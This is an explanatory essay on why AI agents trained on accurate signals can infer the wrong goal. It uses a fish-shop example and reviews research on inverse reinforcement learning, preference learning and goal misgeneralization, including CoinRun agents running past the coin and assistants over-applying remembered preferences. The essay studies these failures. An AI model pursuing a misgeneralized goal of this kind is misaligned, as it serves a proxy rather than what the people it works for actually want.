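The tin of sardines rules out the first goal. The probabilities of the other three depend on how the agent interprets a purchase. Suppose it learns from a purchase only that the customer likes that product. All three goals include both tins, so each has a likelihood of 1 and the priors keep their ratios. Dividing them by their total of 0.9 gives posteriors of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.33. "Any small fish" has the highest posterior because it had the highest prior.

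Two of the three remaining goals include fresh sprats, so the agent now puts the chance that the customer likes sprats at 0.78, up from 0.7 before the first purchase. The signals were all true, but they made the agent more confident of something false. Another hundred tins of anchovies and sardines would leave the figure at 0.78.

### The size principle

The agent can get more out of the same record if it treats each purchase as a random draw from everything the customer likes. Someone who likes 5 products then picks any particular one of them with probability 1/5, and someone who likes 25 does so with probability 1/25. For n purchases, the likelihood of a goal that includes all of them is

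(1/size)ⁿ,

where the size is the number of products in the goal. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the *size principle*. It comes from a framework for generalization that Tenenbaum had worked out earlier with other colleagues.

| Posterior after | Anchovies only | Tinned small fish | Any small fish | Any fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
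| Anchovies, sardines | 0 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Anchovies, sardines, anchovies | 0 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |

The agent now infers the right goal from the same priors and the same purchases. Someone who likes all 25 small fish and chooses evenly among them would pick a tin one time in five, so the chance of three tins in a row is only 1 in 125. Xu and Tenenbaum call this kind of evidence a suspicious coincidence. Each further tin multiplies the odds of "tinned small fish" against "any small fish" by 5, but doesn't rule out either.

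Psychologists call this second reading *strong sampling*. The first calculation follows from *weak sampling*, in which somebody picks the examples without regard to the goal and the learner then finds out whether they fit it.

The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, gives nearly the same answer as strong sampling. It predicts that a customer who values all their liked products equally will choose each of them equally often. With β = 5, as in the earlier example, the posteriors are 0.979 for "tinned small fish" and 0.021 for "any small fish". An agent that uses this model therefore applies a version of the size principle, even if its designers didn't have that principle in mind.

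### Whether people narrow in this way

Learning a word from examples is like learning someone's taste from their purchases, because the learner sees things the word covers but is rarely told what it excludes. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults photographs of objects with invented names, then asked them to pick out the other objects with the same name, such as all the "feps", from 24 more pictures. Some trials gave one example, such as a Dalmatian. Others gave three examples, which could be three Dalmatians, three different dogs, or three different animals. The study also used matching sets of vegetables and vehicles.

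People usually took a new word to mean "dog" after seeing it applied to one Dalmatian, but "Dalmatian" after seeing it applied to three. Xu and Tenenbaum then ran two experiments using toys, each with 36 children aged 3 and 4.

| Participants | Chose other dogs (or peppers, or trucks) after one example | After three examples of the same narrow kind |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 16% |
| Children, first experiment | 31% | 13% |
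| Children, second experiment | 40% | 6% |

The two extra Dalmatians were consistent with "dog", so a learner who only ruled out impossible meanings would have had no reason to change its mind. Seeing more examples did not always make people more cautious. Adults who saw three different dogs chose 91% of the other dogs, and those who saw three different animals chose 87% of the animals that were not dogs.

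In the second experiment with children, the experimenter named one toy three times for one group, and named three similar toys once each for the other. Only the second group sharply narrowed the word's meaning, so the children were counting distinct examples rather than how often they heard the name. Because the customer's anchovies are repeated, an agent that counted the same way would treat the record as two draws instead of three, and give "tinned small fish" a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.98.

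Spencer, Perone and colleagues challenged these findings in 2011. In their experiments, people narrowed only when they saw the three examples side by side. When the examples appeared one at a time, as purchases do, the effect disappeared, even with six examples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, reproduced both results in 12 experiments on 600 people and traced the difference to the order of the questions. In the six experiments where the one-example questions came first, people narrowed by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether or not they saw the examples together. In the six where the three-example questions came first, the effect was absent or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank think that people in the second group still had the three examples in mind when they saw the single one, so they read it narrowly too.

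People also seem to consider who picked the examples, though perhaps less than psychologists first thought. In another study by Xu and Tenenbaum, learners narrowed their guesses more when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the three examples than when the learners had found the same examples by guessing. The difference was 1.49 standard deviations, in a sample of 14 adults. Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Their first attempt, with 195 adults, found a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Pooling all five attempts confirmed an effect, but a smaller one than in the original study. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently.

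People narrow their interpretation at least roughly as the size principle predicts. It is less clear whether an agent should do the same with a shopping record. Mr. Frog's examples were meant to show what a word means, whereas customers choose fish because they want to eat it, not to give a representative sample of their tastes.

### When the learner lacks the narrower concept

The size principle can favour only a goal that the agent can consider. Suppose the shop's catalogue leaves out the packaging, so that the agent cannot describe "tinned small fish", like the earlier agent that sorted products by size alone. That goal then has a prior of 0, and its probability stays at 0 whatever the likelihood. With the other three goals as before, the three purchases raise the probability of "any small fish" to 0.99.

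More data makes this worse, because each tin makes an agent without the right concept more certain that the customer likes fresh sprats. An agent with the concept would get closer to the truth each time. If the first agent's list included a goal even slightly closer to the truth, such as "small fish with a long shelf life", the size principle would at least move the agent in the right direction.

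In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that agents need to represent a situation as people do before they can work out what people value. They study a case where the person lacks a concept that the observer has, which is the reverse of the catalogue problem. Their simulated people walk through mazes towards a pink goal or a yellow one. The mazes contain solid-looking blocks with "notches" that people can walk through, but some of the people don't know this. In two of the three mazes, a person who prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches sees no way to reach it and settles for yellow.

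An IRL agent that assumed everyone understood the notches inferred, confidently and wrongly, that this person preferred yellow. A second agent tried to infer the person's understanding of the maze together with their reward, and it correctly chose pink, although the person had gone to pink only once in three mazes. Rane and colleagues also gave the problem to 100 people, of whom 70% got this case right and at least 98% got each of the three easier cases right.

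Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose by ignoring such differences. This limit is γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the greatest mismatch between the real transition probabilities and those the person has in mind. With γ = 0.9 the first factor is 90, so the limit allows a large loss even when the mismatch is small.

In the shop, the two kinds of gap tend to push the inferred goal in opposite directions. If the agent has no concept of tins, it infers a goal that is too broad. If the customer has never noticed the fresh fish counter but the agent assumes they have, the agent will conclude that they avoid fresh fish, and the goal it infers may be too narrow.

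### A preference for simple descriptions

Even an agent that knows about tins may give "tinned small fish" a low prior because its description is longer. If the prior halves with every condition, "any fish" (no conditions), "any small fish" (one) and "tinned small fish" (two) have priors in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If purchases show only that the customer likes a product, the posteriors keep this ratio, at 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the agent will favour "any fish", which covers everything in the shop.

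A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why neural networks may tend towards simple goals without being designed to. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a simple goal depends on fewer parameters, more are free to take any value, so more settings of the whole network produce that goal. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a plane of possible settings, while fixing two leaves only a line. A search through all the settings is more likely to reach the plane.

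The post calls this a guess and reports no new experiments. It also notes that parameters encode policies, not goals, so the argument works only if simple goals correspond to simple policies. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how many parameter settings produce each goal. The next section discusses experiments on trained agents that measure some of these biases.

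Simpler descriptions are usually broader because we narrow a category by adding a condition to it. But this isn't always true. "Anything in a tin" is as short as "any small fish", and in a catalogue with product codes, the shortest description of the customer's taste might be two codes.

The size principle can also overcome a fairly strong preference for simplicity. After three draws, "any small fish" would still be more probable only if its prior were more than 125 times that of "tinned small fish". With the 4 : 2 : 1 priors, the narrower goal again reaches a probability of 0.98. Simplicity is therefore a more plausible cause of breadth where the learner cannot use the size principle. For example, the agent cannot apply it to the programmer's reward of 1 for every tin of small fish, because that reward carries no information about how anyone chose the agent's training products.

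### Features that never vary

Many IRL methods describe each option by a list of features and try to learn a weight for each. The best-known way to choose among the weights that fit is the method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It looks for a probability distribution over possible behaviour that has the same average features as the person's behaviour and is otherwise as spread out as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of that spread. The resulting probability of a course of behaviour ξ is

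P(ξ) ∝ exp(w · φ(ξ)),

where φ(ξ) lists its features and w their weights. To find the weights, the method repeatedly moves each one by an amount proportional to

(observed average of the feature) − (average the model currently expects).

In the fish shop, suppose the features are "small" and "tinned", and none of the 75 bigger fish comes in a tin. With both weights at 0, the model treats every fish in the shop as equally likely to be bought, so it predicts that a quarter of purchases will be small and a twentieth will be tinned. Every actual purchase was both, so the first adjustments are 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for "small" and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for "tinned".

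If the agent takes those as its new weights, a tin of small fish scores 1.7, fresh sprats score 0.75 and cod scores 0. The method ranks the tins first because it accounts for the many untinned fish the customer passed over. But all the purchases were of small fish, so the method also gives some of the credit to "small" and ranks sprats above cod. If the tins sold out, the agent would send sprats, even though the customer doesn't want sprats or cod.

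A third feature, "is fish", equals 1 for every product in the shop, so its observed and expected averages are both 1 whatever the weights are. The adjustment is therefore always 0, and the weight keeps its starting value. This does no harm as long as the agent buys only fish. If it moves to a supermarket that also sells chicken, the weight on "is fish" helps to decide between cod and chicken, even though its value was chosen by whoever set up the program.

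*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for an agent that keeps a posterior over the weights. Adding the same amount to a feature everywhere multiplies the numerator and denominator of the posterior by the same factor, which cancels. A feature with a constant value is equivalent to such an addition, so the data can't change the agent's prior beliefs about its weight.

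In one example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, and the reward she writes down doesn't penalise it. A reward that did penalise lava would have led to the same behaviour on that map. If the robot treats Alice's reward as complete, it may drive into lava the first time it finds some. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about learning from demonstrations: rewards that fit the demonstrations may differ in their best policy only in states the demonstrator never visited.

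The maximum entropy method spreads its predictions about behaviour as widely as the observed features allow. But in its basic form it still returns one set of weights, without showing which weights the data determined and which kept their starting values. So the method is not neutral about everything missing from the data, though its name can suggest that it is.

### Keeping only the best guess

An agent that returns a single goal can settle on one that is too broad, even if every earlier step went well. In the first calculation, the agent gave "any small fish" a posterior of 0.44. This was the highest of the three, but the goal was still more likely wrong than right by the agent's own estimate. If the agent now keeps only that goal, it will score fresh sprats and tinned sardines the same. The full posterior distinguished them, because the customer liked tinned sardines under every remaining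 goal but liked sprats with a probability of only 0.78.

Other ways to choose one answer can lead to a narrower goal. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes a rule from Ng and Russell's work that picks the reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. In the earlier cupboard example, where the customer always orders tins, this rule would make tins worth 1 and fresh fish worth 0, which is correct. But it works poorly when several actions are equally good, as they are for the fish customer, who likes five tins equally.

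Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis keep the whole posterior instead. Their program repeatedly draws a reward function and a level of carelessness from the prior, works out how an agent with both would behave, and accepts or rejects the draw according to how well it predicts what the observed agent did. The accepted draws form a sample of plausible rewards. In their experiments, policies based on such samples served the observed agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour did. A later section covers the separate problem of how to act on a posterior that still contains several goals.

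### When the shelf limited the choice

The size principle assumes that the customer could have bought any product they like. Suppose instead that they bought the three tins at a station kiosk that sells only those and the other three tins of small fish. Customers there would choose among the same products whether they like only tins, any small fish, or any fish. The likelihood is then 1 over the number of liked products on the shelf, rather than 1 over the size of the goal.

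| What the shelf held | Tinned small fish | Any small fish | Any fish | Chance that the customer likes fresh sprats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 products | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 tins and 5 fresh small fish | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 5 tins | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

At the kiosk, applying the size principle correctly gives the same answer as treating each purchase only as "liked". An agent that failed to account for the shelf would be 98% sure of "tinned small fish" when the evidence supports only 22%. It would be right about this customer by luck, but would infer too narrow a goal for a customer who does enjoy fresh sprats.

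People seem to take into account how the examples they see were selected. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 225 people to imagine that a robot prospecting on a distant planet had found a substance, plaxium, in a series of small rocks. One group was told that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks. The other was told that the robot had picked the first rocks to test positive on a plaxium-sensitive camera. Both groups saw the same rocks. After two rocks, the groups' guesses about larger rocks did not clearly differ. After six and after twelve, the camera group was much more doubtful that larger rocks contained plaxium, since the camera could have detected it in larger rocks but never had.

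People were less successful at accounting for rarity. If large rocks are rare, a camera will seldom find one even if they all contain plaxium, so their absence from the sample is weaker evidence that they lack it. In an experiment with 789 people, Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign that participants allowed for this, although those who were told that large rocks were rare did generalize a little more overall. An agent could make the same mistake by reading too much into the absence of fresh sprats, which the shop stocks for only two weeks a year.

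Another experiment by Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of negative cases, which shopping records lack. A hundred students saw 20 small birds that all had "plaxium blood", and half of the students also saw five other animals without it. The negative cases made students generalize much less if they believed that the researchers had sampled only small birds. They made little difference if students believed that the researchers had looked for plaxium among all the animals, because those students could already infer most of the same information from the absence of other species in the sample.

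The four-goal calculation has the same pattern. If the customer truthfully says that they don't like fresh sprats, both broader goals are ruled out. The probability of "tinned small fish" then rises from 0.22 to 1 for the agent at the kiosk, but only from 0.98 to 1 for the agent in the full shop. The lack of negative cases therefore matters most when the agent has no justification for inferring anything from what is missing.

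A learner that is wrong about which options a person considered can also infer a goal that is wrong without being too broad or too narrow. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packets and paying more.

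Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of mistake in simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrated a route to a robot that was wrong about which other routes the person could have shown it. The typical loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs seldom shifted enough to change its plan. Losses were by far the largest when the best route was unavailable to the person, and the person's real options and the robot's model of them each included routes that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the person chose the route that was worst among those the robot thought were available, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. A robot that imagined too many options also tended to end up less certain than it should have been, whereas the agent that forgets about the kiosk shelf becomes too certain. Whether the mistake makes an agent too certain or not certain enough depends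 on the details of the task.

### When the inferred goal is too narrow

Even in the full shop, the size principle can favour a goal that is too narrow. The goal "only the two familiar tins", which the agent has not yet considered, fits every purchase and includes just two products. If the agent gives this goal a prior of only 0.01 and scales the others down to make room, its posterior is 0.44 after three purchases. If the customer keeps buying the same two tins, the posterior passes 0.99 by the tenth purchase.

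But the customer likes all five tins. If they chose evenly among the five, ten purchases would all come from the same two about once in 10,000 times, so the agent treats the record as overwhelming evidence against the other three. A more ordinary explanation is that people buy what they bought last week. The agent mistakenly counts ten habitual purchases as ten independent choices, an error that the children who ignored repeated namings would probably have avoided.

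Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner starts with equal priors for every possible set of products, the size principle always gives the highest posterior to the set that contains only the observed examples, so the learner doesn't generalize at all. For the fish customer, the list with just the two tins has a likelihood of 1/8, compared with 1/125 for the true list.

If the agent instead averages over all the lists, the chance that the customer likes sprats falls only from 0.50 to about 0.48, because the lists with about half the shop on them are so numerous that they outweigh the short ones. So an agent with equal priors doesn't generalize beyond the two tins if it keeps the best list, and learns almost nothing about the other 98 products if it averages. Grouping the products into sensible categories solves this, as it did earlier, but the agent's goal can then be too broad if the customer's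 own category is missing or has too little weight.

### Which error is likelier

The fish customer chose freely from a full shop. An agent that knew about tins and used the size principle would probably have found the right goal, giving it a posterior of 0.98, or 0.92 if the agent ignored the repeated anchovies. An agent that settled on "any small fish" instead probably treated each purchase only as evidence that the customer liked the item, had no concept of packaging, or had a very strong prior for the broader category.

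Broad errors are more likely when the agent chooses the products and the customer only reacts to them. If the agent sends three tins and the customer gives each five stars, sprats are missing from the record because the agent didn't send any, so their absence isn't evidence about what the customer wants. Weak sampling is then the right assumption, and how far the agent generalizes depends on its prior. Broad errors are also more likely early on, when even an agent that uses the size principle has few examples to weigh against its prior.

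An agent is more likely to infer too narrow a goal when it has a long record of choices that were less free than they look. The shop may have had a small selection, or the customer may have bought out of habit or never noticed another counter. An agent that learns from its own past orders can make the same mistake. If it happens to start by ordering tins and later counts those orders as the customer's free choices, it will become increasingly certain that the customer wants only tins.

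An overly broad goal is also easier to notice than an overly narrow one. A customer who receives fresh sprats will probably complain, which gives the agent the negative case it was missing. If the agent never orders the other three tins, the customer has nothing to complain about and may not know that the shop sells them.

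## What experiments with trained agents show

The fish shop example is invented, but researchers have trained many agents on correct signals and then checked which goals the agents pursued. In most of these experiments, the agent plays a simple game and receives its reward directly. The shopping agent has a harder task because, like robots that learn from comparisons, it first has to infer the reward from someone's preferences.

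### A reward learned from comparisons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots on three tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the learner received pairs of recorded attempts and a label for the better attempt in each pair. It had to work out the reward behind the labels. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers attempt B to attempt A is

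exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two attempts. The robot then practised for a million steps to maximise the reward function that best fitted the labels.

A program produced the labels from the true reward, so they were accurate. They were probably also sparse, in that they covered only a few hundred attempts per task. Each task had 52,326 labels, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 attempts can form. Tien and colleagues tested the learned reward functions on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new attempts, and also trained robots on the true reward.

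| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot behaved badly even though its learned reward function passed the test. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face, where moving it further back also brings it closer to the mouth. The learned function rewarded moving the spoon back, so the robot carried it towards the head and even behind it. The reaching robot folded up its arm and spun, because fast movement had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not.

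The same thing could happen in the fish shop. Suppose the agent learns only from choices between a tin of small fish and a bigger fish. There are 5 × 75 = 375 such pairs, and the rule "any small fish" predicts all of them correctly. The rule would also score 100% on a test of new choices of the same kind. The 5 × 20 = 100 pairs that would reveal the mistake, such as tinned sardines against fresh sprats, never come up.

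Of the experiments on trained agents, this one is the closest to the fish example. The signals are true, the learner infers a reward function from them, and a separate step maximises it. The main difference is that a comparison also shows which attempt was worse, whereas the fish customer's purchases never show what the customer dislikes.

More data did not always help. Tien and colleagues gave the scratching robot more comparisons and a larger network, but it still failed, even though its inputs contained everything it needed to recognise a scratch. It improved greatly once they added one input recording whether it had scratched the itch. The fish shop's catalogue caused the same problem by leaving out packaging.

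In another test, the feeding robot could not observe the food. When it learned the reward from comparisons, it succeeded 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. When it learned the reward the same way but could observe the food, it succeeded 97% of the time. A robot that could not observe the food but was given the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so hiding the food interfered with inferring the goal but hardly affected the robot's ability to carry it out.

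High accuracy on comparisons also predicted later behaviour poorly. Some reward functions with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. However, all these results come from three simulated tasks, and none of the preferences came from people.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

In the best-known experiments, from 2021 and 2022, researchers left out the inference step and gave agents a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level, and gave the agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at finding the coin when it wasn't at the end of a level, and doing it in more levels helped further.

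The coin still had some influence on the agents that had only seen it at the end of the level. They missed a moved coin less often than if it had been invisible. But their main goal seemed to be running to the right. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

The agent's network had one part that chose moves and another that predicted future reward. The second part predicted the most reward just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So although the reward was correct, the two parts had learned different wrong goals from it.

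In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. It had come to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

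Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost them for each wrong one. During training, a guide that knew the order accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this guide too and kept losing points, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 if it had stood still or moved at random instead.

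The agent that followed the guide received accurate feedback after every wrong sphere, but its training had given it little reason to use that feedback. The shopping agent could have the same problem, because a complaint about fresh sprats would help only if the agent had learned to act on complaints.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its instructions were to give the value of an expression once all the variables were known. They showed it ten correct dialogues in which evaluating an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 required asking the user for the two unknown values. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had answered that question.

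Gopher's mistake resembles the fish error because it came from a few accurate examples, all of the same kind. "Ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering" fit all ten dialogues equally well. The two rules first called for different behavior when Gopher was given an expression without an unknown. Gopher is an old model, though, so its mistake is weak evidence of how often a current one would do the same.

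Longer training episodes can include situations that shorter ones leave out. In a third game from Shah and colleagues, the agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training, and they kept collecting shields even after the monsters had gone. Those trained in 100-step episodes switched to apples, having also experienced the time after the monsters were gone.

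### How rare the distinguishing situations can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many distinguishing levels an agent needs to avoid learning the wrong goal, which the CoinRun result suggests might be only a few. They used three other games. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels.

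With standard training, agents in the corner game and the keys game pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that this can happen even if the reward is always correct. Suppose scores on each level range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can get the best possible score on all the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops once the agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop with an agent that has the wrong goal.

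Suppose a programmer trains the shopping agent on 1,000 simulated orders, with 1 point for each tin of small fish. For 990 orders, the shop stocks only tins and bigger fish, and for the other 10, it stocks all 100 products. An agent that picks evenly among the small fish in stock scores 990 on the first group and an average of 2 on the second. Its total of 992 is 0.8% below the best possible score. If training stops once an agent is within 1% of the best score, it can end with this agent, even though four in five of its orders in the full shop will be wrong.

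The wrong goal survived training in these games, as the proof showed it could. Training for much longer made the agents in the dish game only slightly more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with a method that searches for levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. But they assume that the reward stays correct on the rare levels. In a real shop, the agent could learn from a week with sprats in stock only if somebody already knew what the customer thinks of sprats.

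### Goals that outlast their training

Developers often train an AI system in several stages with different objectives, and early goals can affect later ones. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that walked through small mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

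These agents had never had to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had set aside for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

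Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It summarises an agent with ten hidden numbers, *w*, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object with features φ, written as a list of 1s and 0s, has the value φ · *Sw*. The table *S* describes how quickly agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. If training runs until the goal reaches a target value of 1/τ, and the maze contains no other object, the new hidden numbers are approximately

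*w*′ = *w* + [(1/τ − φ · *Sw*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ,

where ‖*S*ᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *S*ᵀφ, and *S*ᵀ is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. The formula becomes much simpler if the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them. Training then takes the gap between the goal's current value and its target, and shares it equally among the goal's features.

Suppose the target in the fish shop is 2 and the features are "small", "fresh" and "tinned". One agent learns to buy fresh small fish for a previous customer, then tinned small fish for the current one. Another agent learns only the second goal.

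| Training | Small | Fresh | Tinned | Value of fresh small fish | Value of tinned small fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh small fish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fresh small fish, then tinned small fish | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Tinned small fish only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, tinned small fish already have a value of 1 because they are small. Training adds the missing 1 by raising "small" and "tinned" by 0.5 each. Nothing in the second stage lowers "fresh", so it keeps its old value. As a result, the agent would choose fresh small fish over tinned ones about 62% of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only tinned small fish.

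Brown and Young fitted 57 settings and used them for 298 agents, including 190 from training runs with other variations, such as irrelevant objects in the maze. The method predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When fitted only to agents with one goal, it also predicted what agents with two goals would do. But a version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

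These agents all used the same kind of network, training algorithm and maze, and each was trained only once, so the preference for shape may not generalise far beyond this setup. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. We can't tell from either result whether a shopping agent would give more weight to "small" or to "tinned".

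### Assistants that remember a preference

Language-model assistants are closer to the shopping agent, because they store what users say about their tastes and use it in later conversations. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, set aside a remembered preference when it didn't apply. The test has 1,227 pairs of situations, based on 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair contain the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

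Depending on the model, the assistant used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and gave a suitable answer to both in only 3.6% to 18.3%. The models did better when they could choose from four ready-made replies, getting 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs right. They still tended to apply the preference everywhere when given fewer memories or a stricter prompt.

In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, they have just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 told them to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later, which the test counted as a failure. That seems harsh, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may well prefer to wait. The scores also leave out pairs in which a model gave a conditional answer such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company", which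 could be helpful in practice, and another language model did the marking. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which appeared in all eight models.

The preference in this test is an accurate signal that the user may have given only once. The assistant extends it to the wrong situations rather than to the wrong products, as if the shopping agent bought the customer's favourite tins for a guest who can't eat fish. The situation also contains the information the assistant needs, whereas the fish customer's record contains nothing about sprats.

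The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has a design closer to the fish example. It showed nine language models a user's past choices, in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that was harmless and formal over one that was fair and informal. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose a harmless, informal assistant or a fair, formal one. They predicted the choice that matched the user's value only 30% of the time.

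The models did no better with 40 examples than with 5. They could not have learned the answer from more examples, because every example paired the value with the same feature. Either prediction fits the user's choices, so the 30% measures an inductive bias. Asking the models to look for the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have a different bias.

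Language models can make a similar mistake when a person's stated preferences don't answer a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. On almost every question that the rankings left open, all four models picked the bundle with the person's favourite item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. Only a few answers mentioned that this was an assumption. In a different task, two of the models made the opposite mistake and said they couldn't tell, even though the stated preferences contained the answer.

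Language models can also extend preferences too little. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that they were worse at following a preference in new cases with the same underlying reason than in the original cases. An assistant that sometimes extends preferences too far and sometimes too little might buy tinned anchovies for the guest, yet never suggest tinned sprats to the customer who would enjoy them.

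### Wrong goals or missing abilities

A lack of skill, rather than wrong goals, could explain these agents' mistakes. If so, more capable agents would make fewer of them even without better information about what people want. The researchers tested this in several ways.

Tien and colleagues scored the same behaviour with both the learned and the true reward functions. In the feeding task, the robot's bad behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward, and the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. The two functions also ranked the behaviours in opposite orders in the other two tasks. The badly behaved robots had therefore succeeded at maximising the learned reward, and the fault was in that reward. Robots trained on the true reward usually succeeded, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

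In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that reached the end without the coin as pursuing the wrong goal. They also applied their test for distinguishing agents from devices in a small grid world. The test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to where its goal used to be, but only 7% to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

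Shah and colleagues drew the same contrast using the agent that followed a guide. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When it followed the wrong guide, it could still get around obstacles. The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained likewise scored well on the distinguishing levels when measured against the wrong goal.

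These tests show that the agents could still find their way around, but not always that they could have recognised the right goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that predicted reward gave much the same output with or without a coin in view, so the agent may hardly have distinguished coins from the background. Agents that saw a few moved coins during training did learn to look for them, but because their training was different, this doesn't show that the original agent could recognise coins. The shopping agent whose catalogue doesn't list packaging is a similar borderline case, because it could not pick out the tins even if the customer asked for them.

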